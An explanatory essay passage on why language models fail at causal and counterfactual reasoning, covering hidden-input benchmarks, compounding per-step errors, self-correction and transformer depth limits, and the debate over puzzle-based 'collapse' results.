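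The loops are probably not what made these programs hard. In both examples that Vashishtha and colleagues print, the loops contain only "pass", a Python statement that does nothing.

A bigger problem is that the printed prompts don't say what values the hidden inputs can take. In one example, the program returns (x + r1) × (r1 + r2 × r3) unless x equals r1. It returned 3,640 for x = 16, and the question is what it could have returned for x = 18. These are three of the combinations that fit:

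| r1 | r2 | r3 | Output for x = 16 | Output for x = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 26 × 140 = 3,640 | 28 × 140 = 3,920 |
| 19 | 5 | 17 | 35 × 104 = 3,640 | 37 × 104 = 3,848 |
| 4 | 2 | 89 | 20 × 182 = 3,640 | 22 × 182 = 4,004 |

If the hidden inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 15, only 3,920 is valid. If they go up to 20, 3,848 is also valid, and wider limits allow still more answers. A model can reason perfectly and still fail to match the official set. The interventional version doesn't have this problem because it states all three values. Some of the 58-point drop for o4-mini may reflect missing information rather than weak abduction.

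This may lower thorough models' scores the most, because they are more likely to find valid answers that the official set leaves out. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) describes a similar effect in a task where models infer a program's input from its output. Several inputs can produce the same output, so grading against one recorded input can reject a correct answer. Models set to reason with more effort gave more of these valid but unexpected answers. That could help explain why o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o with three hidden inputs, though nobody seems to have checked.

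### Loops

Loops had nearly the opposite effect. With loops, o4-mini scored 74.4%, almost the same as its 76.2% on simple branches, but GPT-4o fell to 4.4%. Most of the general models scored below 10% when the prompt concealed r, although they could score above 70% on the same programs when it revealed r.

One of the printed programs keeps two totals that start at 0 and a counter c that runs 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each round, it adds r + c to the first total and 2c to the second. If the first total is then larger, the program subtracts 5 from it. After x rounds, it adds the two totals, divides by 5 and drops any fraction. The output was 36 for x = 10, and the question is what the output would have been for x = 8.

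A solver can find r by trying whole numbers, which is easier than solving an equation because the number of times the program subtracts 5 depends on r. With x = 10, r = 8 gives 35, r = 9 gives 36 and r = 10 gives 37, so r is 9. After eight rounds with r = 9, the totals are 60 and 56, which give an output of 23.

If the prompt had included r, eight rounds would have been enough. The three trials above take 30 rounds, each with several numbers to update. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) notes that predicting what a program does typically gets harder as the run gets longer. This fits the contrast with branches, since an extra "if" adds at most one test to a run, while a loop can add dozens of steps, and a solver who doesn't know r may have to repeat them all. A reasoning model can write out those steps, but general models write much shorter replies, so they have less room to try several values.

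Training may add to the difficulty. According to *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026), models mostly learn from examples of programs running forward, and those examples are not enough to teach them to work back from an output to an input.

### What the reasoning looked like

Vashishtha and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and describe three ways in which it typically went wrong:

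- **Brute-force enumeration:** The model lists values of r and runs the program with each one until the output fits.
- **Arbitrary assumption:** The model decides that the problem is too complex and picks a value, such as r = 3, without using the observed output.
- **Unnecessary case-splitting:** The model divides the problem into cases and subcases (r above or below 0, then one stopping point or another) and goes round in circles.

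Brute-force enumeration is a legitimate way to perform abduction, whereas making an arbitrary assumption skips it. With r between 2 and 8, enumeration takes at most seven runs and finds every value that fits. It was the easiest method in the loop example. It fails when the range is unknown or too large to search, or when the model makes a mistake in one of many runs.

To measure such problems, the researchers had o4-mini rate each reply from 1 to 5 on planning and on execution. Planning meant working backwards from the observed output to r and then forwards to the new output. Execution meant doing the arithmetic and following the program correctly.

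Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5 models had better execution ratings in all four groups of programs, but not better planning ratings. The 7-billion-parameter model had better planning ratings than the 32-billion-parameter model in three of the four groups, and better ones than the 72-billion-parameter model on deeper branches and loops. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that making models larger improves computation but not abduction.

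The instructions to o4-mini weaken this conclusion. They require the lowest planning rating for any reply that starts by trying values of r, even if it then finds the right one. A large model that searched carefully and answered correctly would be rated a poor planner. Qwen2.5-72B had higher exact-match scores than the 7-billion-parameter model in every group, including 9.0% against 3.3% on loops. The ratings are good evidence that larger models didn't use the backwards-then-forwards method more often, but weaker evidence that they were no better at finding hidden values.

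Other research found that some of the errors occur after abduction. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) divided the task into stages and tested models that included GPT-5. The models often failed in the last stage, where they had to compute the altered outcome, and gave stock answers instead. In tasks based on code, they also had particular trouble with intermediate values, which the program's text doesn't show.

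### Results from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of hidden and revealed inputs on 2026 models. In the nearest equivalent, *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) generated programs with up to ten variables, each with its own outside factor. GPT-5.5 answered 44.7% of the questions correctly when the variables had meaningless names and 60.9% when the programs dealt with medical topics.

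The scoring differs from that of Vashishtha and colleagues in two ways. A reply must give the right value for every variable, not just one output, which makes the test harder. But if a counterfactual question has several valid outcomes, the reply needs to give only one of them.

Half of the questions are interventional and half are counterfactual, and GPT-5.5's two scores are averages over both kinds. It averaged 44.7% on the questions about meaningless variables, so it got at most 89% of the interventional ones right, even if it missed every counterfactual one. GPT-5.5 therefore made mistakes even on questions that require no abduction. The average isn't enough to work out how much worse it did on the counterfactual questions.

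Another test, *ReplaySCM* (2026), hid the equations instead of the input values. In one illustrative case, GPT-5.4 had to write a system's equations from experimental results without knowing the causal order of the variables. Its equations fully reproduced only 44% of the experiments it had seen and 25% of new ones. It succeeded when it received a correct set of equations for the same system and had to construct an alternative. In the test's main results, models were also much better at editing a causal system than at discovering one.

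## Errors that accumulate from step to step

Longer causal questions may be harder simply because they have more steps where a model can make an error. If each step carries a small risk of error, an eight-step calculation will go wrong more often than a four-step one, even if no single step is harder. This explanation makes specific predictions that can be tested against the CounterBench scores.

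### A formula for yes/no chains

Suppose a model follows a chain of events, each of which happens exactly when the one before it does. At each link, the model writes the wrong value with probability e, independently of the other links.

If a model has probability e of making a mistake at each link, the value is right with probability 1 − e after one link. After two links, the value is right if the model made either no mistakes or two, because a second mistake turns the wrong value back into the right one. With e = 10%, the probability of a right value after two links is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

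For longer chains, let A_n be the probability that the value is right after n links. It is right after one more link if it was right and the model copies it correctly, or if it was wrong and the model slips:

A_{n+1} = A_n(1 − e) + (1 − A_n)e

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

A_{n+1} − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(A_n − 1/2)

Each link therefore multiplies the model's lead over chance by 1 − 2e. The lead starts at 1/2, because the question states the first value, so

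accuracy = 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2e)^n

The formula also holds for links that contain NOT, since reversing a value doesn't change whether the model has it right. With an error rate of e = 10% per link, accuracy is 70% after four links, 58% after eight and 51% after twenty. Accuracy falls faster for numerical answers, because a second mistake rarely restores the right number. It is roughly (1 − e)^n after n links, or 66%, 43% and 12% for the same three lengths.

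### Predicting nine variables from five

The CounterBench scores of GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, fell as the questions grew, and they can be used to test the formula (1 − 2e)^n. A straight chain of five variables has four links, and one of nine has eight. Doubling the number of links, n, squares the value of the formula, so the five-variable score is enough to predict the nine-variable one.

With CausalCoT, the model scored 67.0% on five variables, so (1 − 2e)^4 is 0.34 and e is about 11.8%. Squaring 0.34 gives 0.116, so the predicted accuracy on nine variables is 55.8%. The measured accuracy was 55.5%.

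With CoIn, the five-variable score was 92.0%, so (1 − 2e)^4 is 0.84 and e is about 2.1%. With the same e, the predicted score for nine variables is 85.3%, but the model scored only 73.5%.

The CausalCoT match is closer than the data can justify. The 67.0% comes from 200 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 74%. Starting scores in that interval would predict anything from 52% to 61% on nine variables, so the prediction was unlikely to fail and the match is a weak test of it.

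The CoIn prediction missed by about 2.6 standard errors, counting the uncertainty in both scores. The scores for six, seven and eight variables were also 6 to 13 points below the formula's predictions. An unusually good result on five variables may explain part of the gap. An error rate of 4% per link fits the four larger sizes to within about 1.5 standard errors, but it predicts 86% on five variables, below the observed 92%. If the error rate were constant, a fit this poor across all five sizes would occur by chance about once in 20 tries, and more often if questions from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. The CoIn scores are therefore weak evidence against a constant error rate.

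The number of variables minus one is also only a rough measure of the number of steps, because many CounterBench graphs branch and so have a shorter longest path. If the nine-variable questions needed six steps on average instead of eight, the CausalCoT prediction would rise to 60%, still within about one standard error of the measured score. The CoIn prediction would rise to 88%, even further from its measured score.

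### Where the mistakes occurred

Chen and colleagues sorted the errors in a random sample of 50 cases into three kinds. A relation error means the model misread the causal graph or the given values. An inference error means it read them correctly but worked out the wrong value for the outcome. A conclusion error means it computed the right value and then gave the opposite answer.

| Kind of error | CausalCoT | CoIn |
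|---|---|---|
| Relations | 12% | 50% |
| Inference | 86% | 46% |
| Conclusion | 2% | 4% |

Mistakes that accumulate during the calculation could explain the large share of inference errors under CausalCoT, but so could a bad method used from the start. Chen and colleagues don't report the step at which each answer first went wrong, which would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

GPT-4o mini answered about 40% of all the questions incorrectly with CausalCoT and 20% with CoIn, so the shares in the CoIn column are of a smaller number of errors. If the sampled shares apply to this model, inference errors fell from about 35 per 100 questions to 9, while relation errors rose from about 5 to 10.

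It is more likely that the two prompts expose the same misreading at different points than that CoIn makes the model worse at reading. CausalCoT has the model list only arrows, such as Druk → Plog, which don't show whether Druk causes Plog or prevents it. CoIn also has it write out the rule, such as "Plog: NOT Druk". A model that misses the NOT would list the arrows correctly under CausalCoT and make the error during inference, but under CoIn the error would already appear in the list of relations.

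CoIn's final check also can't catch a misread relation. The model recomputes each event from the rules it has written down and looks for mismatches. This can reveal a calculation error, but a rule based on a misread relation gives the same wrong value both times.

### One missed "not"

The nine-variable question about whether Wrox would occur without Nuv and Splee shows how a single mistake travels. The table compares the right values with those in the wrong CausalCoT answer that Chen and colleagues print, where 1 means that the event occurs:

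| Event | Rule | Right value | CausalCoT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Druk | Nuv | 0 | 0 |
| Plog | NOT Druk | 1 | 0 |
| Skrim | Plog | 1 | 0 |
| Zimb | Skrim OR Druk | 1 | 0 |
| Yurd | Zimb | 1 | 0 |
| Wrox | Yurd | 1 | 0 |

Because the reply misses the NOT in Plog's rule, its answer is no instead of yes, even though every later value follows correctly from the one before. The reply also rules out Zimb as soon as it has ruled out Druk, before checking Skrim, but this second mistake caused no further errors.

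This question departs from the formula in two ways. First, the graph has nine variables and nine arrows, but the longest path from Nuv to Wrox has only six links, and a mistake about Splee or Blen doesn't change the answer. Second, because of the OR, the model can make a mistake and still answer correctly. If it had wrongly decided that Druk occurs, it would have ruled out Plog and Skrim, but Druk alone would still have produced Zimb, so the answer would still have been yes.

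With an error rate of 11.8% per step, the formula for eight links predicts 55.8% accuracy. Applying this question's actual rules, with the same error rate at each of the six steps, gives 64%. Two questions with nine variables can therefore differ considerably in difficulty even if every step is equally reliable.

### Do errors breed further errors?

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested these assumptions on much longer tasks. They began with the version for numerical answers. If each step succeeds with probability p and no mistake is ever repaired, the number of steps a model can complete with overall success rate s is

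H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, so a small improvement in accuracy per step makes a large difference on long tasks.

In one experiment, the model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. Each turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from training. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn, so the error rate rose as the task went on.

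Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals increased. Larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct history, but they too became less accurate when the history contained mistakes. This may be because language models learn to continue a text with whatever seems most likely, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another.

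This effect is too small to explain the low CoIn score on nine variables. When the answer is yes or no, mistakes after the first can only help, because the value is already wrong and another flip may correct it. In the worst case, where no mistake is ever undone, accuracy on nine variables would be 0.92 × 0.92, or 85%, which is almost the same as the original prediction and well above 73.5%.

A mixture of easy and hard questions doesn't explain the shortfall either. If the model made all its mistakes on half of the questions, the predicted accuracy on nine variables would rise to 87%, because the other half would always be correct. For accuracy to fall to 73.5%, the model must make its first mistake sooner in the larger questions. Its error rate per link would have to be about 4.5% on nine variables, twice the 2.1% on five.

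### Steps that are harder than others

Larger questions may have a higher average error rate because they contain more difficult steps. A nine-variable question, for example, has more room for a NOT followed by an OR than a five-variable one. If most links rarely cause errors and a few often do, accuracy depends on how many error-prone links a question contains, and the total number of links predicts it poorly.

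In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found an extreme case of this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to swap places. They gave the models the winning strategy and had them make one move at a time, with no record of earlier moves. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on the larger puzzles the models got a few moves wrong more than half the time. The difficult moves also differed from model to model.

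The share of puzzles solved rose and fell as the puzzles got longer, which a constant error rate could not produce. GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning effort and with each move chosen by a vote among several attempts, solved 20% of puzzles that needed 195 moves, all of those that needed 224, none of those that needed 255 and 96% of those that needed 288.

Voting works well when separate attempts at the same step fail independently. Suppose each attempt at a yes/no step is right 90% of the time, and the model keeps trying until one answer is three votes ahead. The wrong answer then wins about once in 730 times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses this kind of voting and calculates that a million-step task could succeed even if nearly one in ten attempts at a step fails. But on the moves that GPT-5.2 usually got wrong, more votes made the wrong move more likely to win.

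Mistakes also clustered in another long task. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a fixed-length code calculated from a text, through 196 dependent steps. Software did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each step to the next. On one provider's servers, the model was exactly right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer. With 99% accuracy at each step, only about 14% of runs would have succeeded. The observed success rate of 62% would require 99.75% accuracy at each step.

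That figure leaves out 71 runs that produced no result. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. The failures were also far from random, as seven of the long runs skipped the same rounds, 40 to 47 of 64, and no successful run skipped them.

Within one task, the error rate can also rise for some kinds of step and not for others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, a series of 400 simple records. For each one, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and say whether the record had appeared before. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and the error rate for additions stayed at around 0.4% per step. But the rate of first mistakes in spotting repeated records rose from 0.2% in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some repeats in the second half were much further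 apart.

### When a model corrects itself

The effect of a slip also depends on whether the model detects it. Serval added 10 to the counter partway through the task, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. The later steps were right but started from a wrong value, which is how the formula treats a mistake. When a reminder of the true count came before each record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

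In other tasks, models often recover from errors without help. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small 2024 model, had answered correctly. They altered one step of the model's written reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The mistake led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. On the easy problems, the model usually continued with the right value as if the altered step were not there.

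The altered steps contained changed numbers in the mathematics problems and false statements in the others. For a fairer comparison, Jia and Mu also changed numbers in longer arithmetic problems from the hard set. Those mistakes led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, so the difficulty of the task mattered much more than the type of alteration.

If a model corrects the same share of its own errors at every question size, the formula still holds, with e counting only the errors left uncorrected. If it corrects a smaller share on harder questions, accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts. This could explain the CoIn scores. GPT-4o mini might make errors equally often per link in small and large questions but leave twice as many uncorrected in the large ones. No one seems to have tested this on causal questions.

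Reasoning models recover much better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine open models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. In most experimental conditions, the models still reached the right answer almost every time. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" often came before a recovery. Rewording the reasoning without changing its content removed these expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy. The test used only problems that all nine models could already solve, so recovery may be less reliable on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

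Early mistakes did more damage than late ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that accuracy drops substantially after a small change to a correct first step, and concludes that researchers have overestimated models' ability to correct themselves. Position doesn't matter in the formula, since a flip at any link ruins the answer. If models were equally likely to notice a mistake at every later step, early mistakes should even do less harm, because models would have more chances to catch them. The first steps on a causal question are usually reading the relations and working out what the observed facts imply, so mistakes there may be especially hard to undo.

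Reasoning models also don't seem to make more mistakes because of earlier ones. When Sinha and colleagues turned on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier total was wrong. The models' written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Telling models to check their previous totals worked less well, because checking made the replies longer and introduced new mistakes.

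Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could add 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a constant error rate, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. If following a causal link were as easy as one of these additions, GPT-5 would be more than 99.9% accurate on both four and eight links, and the difference would be too small to detect in a test of ordinary size.

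Accumulation at that rate would fit the results of Maasch and colleagues, in which error rose with the number of mediators for most models but not for the reasoning model o1. It can't explain why GPT-5.2-high, a later and stronger model than GPT-5, predicted only 64% of the seven-variable systems correctly in the simulated laboratory of Yang and colleagues. That task must contain steps far harder than an addition, such as deciding which equations fit the measurements.

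## Limits on computation and on keeping track

A causal question may also be hard because it needs more computation than a model can do, or more intermediate values than the model can keep track of. If so, accuracy should stay steady until questions exceed the limit and then drop, even if every step is easy. Measuring how much computation a causal question takes helps show whether such limits matter at the sizes researchers test.

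### A causal question as a circuit

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a Boolean circuit as a graph without loops whose nodes are inputs or AND, OR and NOT gates. A deterministic causal question about yes/no variables has the same form. The outside factors are the inputs, each equation is a gate or a small group of gates, and the outcome asked about is the output. An intervention replaces one variable's gates with a fixed value. Once the solver knows the outside factors, answering the question means evaluating the circuit.

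The nine-variable question about Wrox makes a very small circuit. Most of its rules only copy a value (Druk copies Nuv, Skrim copies Plog, and Yurd and Wrox copy Zimb). Without the copies, two gates are left:

- Plog = NOT Nuv
- Zimb = Plog OR Nuv

The output is "Nuv or not Nuv", which is always yes.

A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence of gates in which each needs the previous one's output. If any one of eight causes is enough for Y, a solver can combine the causes in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, then combine the last two. This takes seven OR gates but has a depth of only three, because the gates in each round can run at the same time. If nine variables form a chain in which each happens only when the one before it does not, the circuit has eight NOT gates and a depth of eight. A solver can shortcut this chain by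 counting the NOTs, since an even number leaves the first value unchanged. Mixtures of AND, OR and NOT generally have no such shortcut.

Anyone can also turn a circuit into a causal question by giving each gate a nonsense name, so these questions are in general as hard as working out a circuit's output from its inputs, which is called the circuit value problem. An ordinary computer solves this problem quickly, one gate at a time, but computer scientists believe that no method can always avoid working through many gates in sequence.

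### Answering without writing anything down

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass a text through a stack of layers and then produce one token. The argument that they have limited room to compute runs as follows:

1. The number of layers is fixed. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, however long the question is.
2. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, so it adds only a limited amount of sequential work. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a circuit whose depth does not grow with the length of the text can reproduce the whole pass. Its gates can also take a majority vote among their inputs. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision.
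3. Causal questions can have any depth, and shallow circuits of manageable size probably cannot evaluate all of them. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.
4. For any transformer that answers at once, some causal questions are therefore too deep.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for arithmetic, under a similar assumption, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. A transformer with any fixed number of layers cannot immediately answer all arithmetic expressions beyond some length unless its width grows extremely fast as the expressions get longer.

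Written reasoning removes this limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it reads, so the next token gets another full pass through the layers. Li and colleagues proved that with T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any circuit of T gates. At each step it looks up a gate's inputs, computes the output and writes it down. Feng and colleagues showed that a transformer with only five layers can write out the solution to an arithmetic expression of any length.

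The number of reasoning steps also affects what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the range of solvable problems grows only slightly if the number of steps increases with the logarithm of the question's length, which means a fixed number of extra steps each time the length doubles. The range grows much more if the number of steps increases in proportion to the length. A causal question with every value stated needs about one step per gate, so a proportional increase is enough.

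These proofs show what a network could do with the right parameters, but training may not find those parameters. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on the circuit value problem and other tasks. Networks that wrote out intermediate values did far better than those that answered directly, especially among networks with few layers. A third group learned to predict the same intermediate values during training but did not write them out before answering. This group did worse than the networks that wrote them out, so the benefit did not come only from the extra information in the training data.

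### Why the theorems allow nine variables

Feng and colleagues proved that for any transformer "there exists a problem size" at which it fails. Their theorem doesn't specify that size, so it doesn't rule out perfect immediate answers about nine variables. The longest path through nine variables has eight links, far fewer than the number of layers in a typical model. A link may need more than one layer, and reading the rules also takes some layers, but the theorems don't show that 32 layers are too few.

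*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that a related theorem guarantees failure for Qwen2.5-7B only once the prompt reaches about 10^(10^34) tokens.

A practical limit could still be much lower than a provable one. Kurtulush tested three small models from 2024 with and without written reasoning. On school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps, Qwen2.5-32B answered 39.9% correctly when it had to reply at once and 93.8% when it could write out its reasoning. On science exam questions, most of which depend on knowledge, the scores were 94.5% and 95.2%. Immediate answers became less accurate as the number of dependent steps rose, while accuracy with written reasoning stayed roughly level.

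Part of that gap may come from training, because mathematics texts usually show the working, so models get little practice answering without it. But Feng and colleagues trained networks specifically to answer directly, and the networks' accuracy mostly stayed below 60%. Limited depth is therefore a plausible reason that models do poorly when they answer short problems immediately, although the theorems don't prove it.

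A depth limit is a poor explanation for the CounterBench results. With standard prompting, GPT-4o mini was at chance level even on five variables, where a depth limit should have done the least harm. With CoIn, the model wrote down the variables one by one, which should have removed the limit, yet its accuracy still fell as the questions grew.

### When hidden factors multiply the cases

If a question states every outside factor, the solver evaluates one circuit once. If k yes/no factors are hidden, up to 2^k circuits could be the right one. A solver without a better method has to evaluate the circuit for each combination, discard the combinations that contradict the observed facts, then make the supposed change and evaluate the rest again. For a system with nine rules, the first round alone takes this many steps:

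| Hidden yes/no factors | Combinations | Rules to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,216 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9,437,184 |

Observed facts can remove most of this work. Suppose an alarm sounds exactly when all ten of its sensors are working. If it sounds, only one combination is possible, and the solver finds it in one step. If it stays silent, 1,023 combinations remain. The amount of work therefore depends on what was observed as well as on the number of hidden factors. The work also shrinks when hidden factors belong to separate parts of the system. Ten factors, each with its own observed effect, need at most 20 checks, two for each factor.

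No known method avoids the doubling in every case. Checking whether any combination fits the observed facts is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem with no known method that is always fast. Letting a model write out its reasoning doesn't change this. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the length of the reasoning grows as a fixed power of the question's length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as some fixed power of that length.

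Three yes/no factors make only eight cases, which a model can easily list. But the programs of Vashishtha and colleagues with three hidden inputs use whole numbers, and if each input could be anything from 1 to 15, there would be 3,375 combinations. Any model that writes out its steps would need a long time to try them all, so the low scores on those programs could partly reflect the size of the search.

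### Four stages of a counterfactual

The other possible limit is on keeping track of values that the question doesn't state. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, which appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, tested this by dividing counterfactual questions into four stages:

1. Identify the variables: the cause, the outcome, any mediator between them, and any covariate (a background factor that may influence the others).
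2. Draw the causal graph.
3. Identify what the question changes.
4. Work out the mediator and the outcome after the change.

For example, a student from a low-income family has no tutoring, studies five hours a week and scores 78 on an exam. With tutoring, the student would study nine hours and score 85. The solver first computes the new mediator (study hours), M′ = f_M(x′, z), from the changed cause x′ (tutoring) and the covariate z (family income). It then computes the new outcome (exam score), Y′ = f_Y(x′, M′, z). This version has no hidden outside factor, so it needs no abduction.

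The researchers converted 11 existing datasets to this format, with about 48,000 questions on text, images, mathematics and code. They tested seven models, most of them from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At each stage, they gave the models the correct answers to the earlier stages, so that a mistake in one stage could not affect the next.

The models drew the graph well, with F1 scores mostly above 90%, but had more trouble identifying the variables, especially the mediator, which is often implicit. Averaged over the 11 datasets, GPT-5's F1 was 78% for causes, 80% for outcomes and 74% for mediators. Mediators lagged further behind for Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, which scored 73%, 69% and 60%. The researchers conclude that implicit mediators are the main bottleneck.

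Some of that difficulty probably comes from having to guess which mediator the dataset's makers had in mind. In one example, a person running a marathon collapses, and the expected mediator is dehydration. The researchers treat "overexertion" as a mistake because the text doesn't directly support it, but it doesn't mention dehydration either.

Results from the fourth stage support this suspicion. Five of the seven models, including GPT-5, scored higher on the changed mediator than on the original one in all 11 datasets, even though working out how a mediator would change should be harder than naming it. The fourth-stage prompt already gave them the original mediator, which shows what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

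The fourth stage also gives better evidence that extra steps reduce accuracy. In every dataset, every model scored lower on the changed outcome than on the changed mediator. GPT-5 averaged 77% on the outcome and 83% on the mediator. The outcome depends on the mediator, so a model that gets the mediator wrong will often get the outcome wrong too.

### Distance and working memory

In a smaller experiment, the same researchers varied how far back in the text a model had to look for the information that determines a mediator. They based it on the n-back task from psychology, in which people see a series of items and say whether the current one matches the item n places earlier. It used only one dataset, about computer code. These are the F1 scores:

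| Model | One step back | Two steps back | Three steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 72.2% | 63.5% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 58.3% | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4% | 26.1% | 7.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.5% | 47.2% | 3.6% |

The researchers compare this to the limits of human working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind while using them. The decline fits that comparison better than it fits a constant error rate. o4-mini kept 88% of its score from one step to two. If it had lost the same share again, it would have scored about 56% at three steps, but it scored 9.7%.

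The comparison with an n-back task is loose, because a person doing the task can no longer see the earlier items, while a transformer can look up any earlier token in its prompt. The transformer can't look up a value only when that value was never written down, such as a mediator it has to infer. If the model writes out its reasoning, even that value becomes text once the model has computed it.

The settings may also have caused some of the drop. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* lists a maximum reply of 2,048 tokens for all its experiments. Reasoning models often write more than that, and they would be most likely to run out of tokens on the longest paths. The listed settings also end a reply at the first line break, although the prompt asks for the mediator on the third line. The researchers can't have applied both exactly as printed, so it is hard to know how much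 the models could write. The paper also doesn't report how many three-step questions there were.

The Tower of Hanoi provides a clearer case of losing track. In this puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints an attempt at the seven-disk version by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The first 22 moves are correct. The model then moves disk 5 from peg A to peg C, although in the shortest solution that disk has been on C since move 16. The reply lists moves without recording where the disks are, so the model has to reconstruct their positions from a growing list. The model stops after 63 moves and states that all the disks are on C, but the puzzle takes at least 127.

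### The dispute over sudden collapse

The best-known evidence for a hard limit also comes from puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be enlarged step by step: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocks World (rearranging stacks of blocks) and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

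Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size. On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat their reasoning versions. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both. The reasoning models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, then shorter reasoning as they neared the size at which they failed. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping didn't help. The researchers concluded that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

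#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. Some models broke off long lists of moves with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs worked, but there were too few trials for firm conclusions.

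Lawsen also pointed out that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a three-person boat can take at most five pairs across, while a boat for four or more can take any number. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-person boat for six or more pairs and counted every attempt at those puzzles as a failure.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They also answered the objection about output limits by noting that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, all 255 moves would take about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before that limit, and suggests that they stopped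 early because of wrong estimates of how much they could write, which could explain incomplete lists of moves but not a wrong move near the start.

Solution length also does not easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, yet the model solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models therefore saw few of them in training.

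#### How a steady error rate can look like a collapse

For the Tower of Hanoi, no hard limit is needed to produce a sudden fall. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so even a constant error rate makes accuracy drop steeply. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong and never recovers, its chance of solving the puzzle is:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
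| 6 | 63 | 53% |
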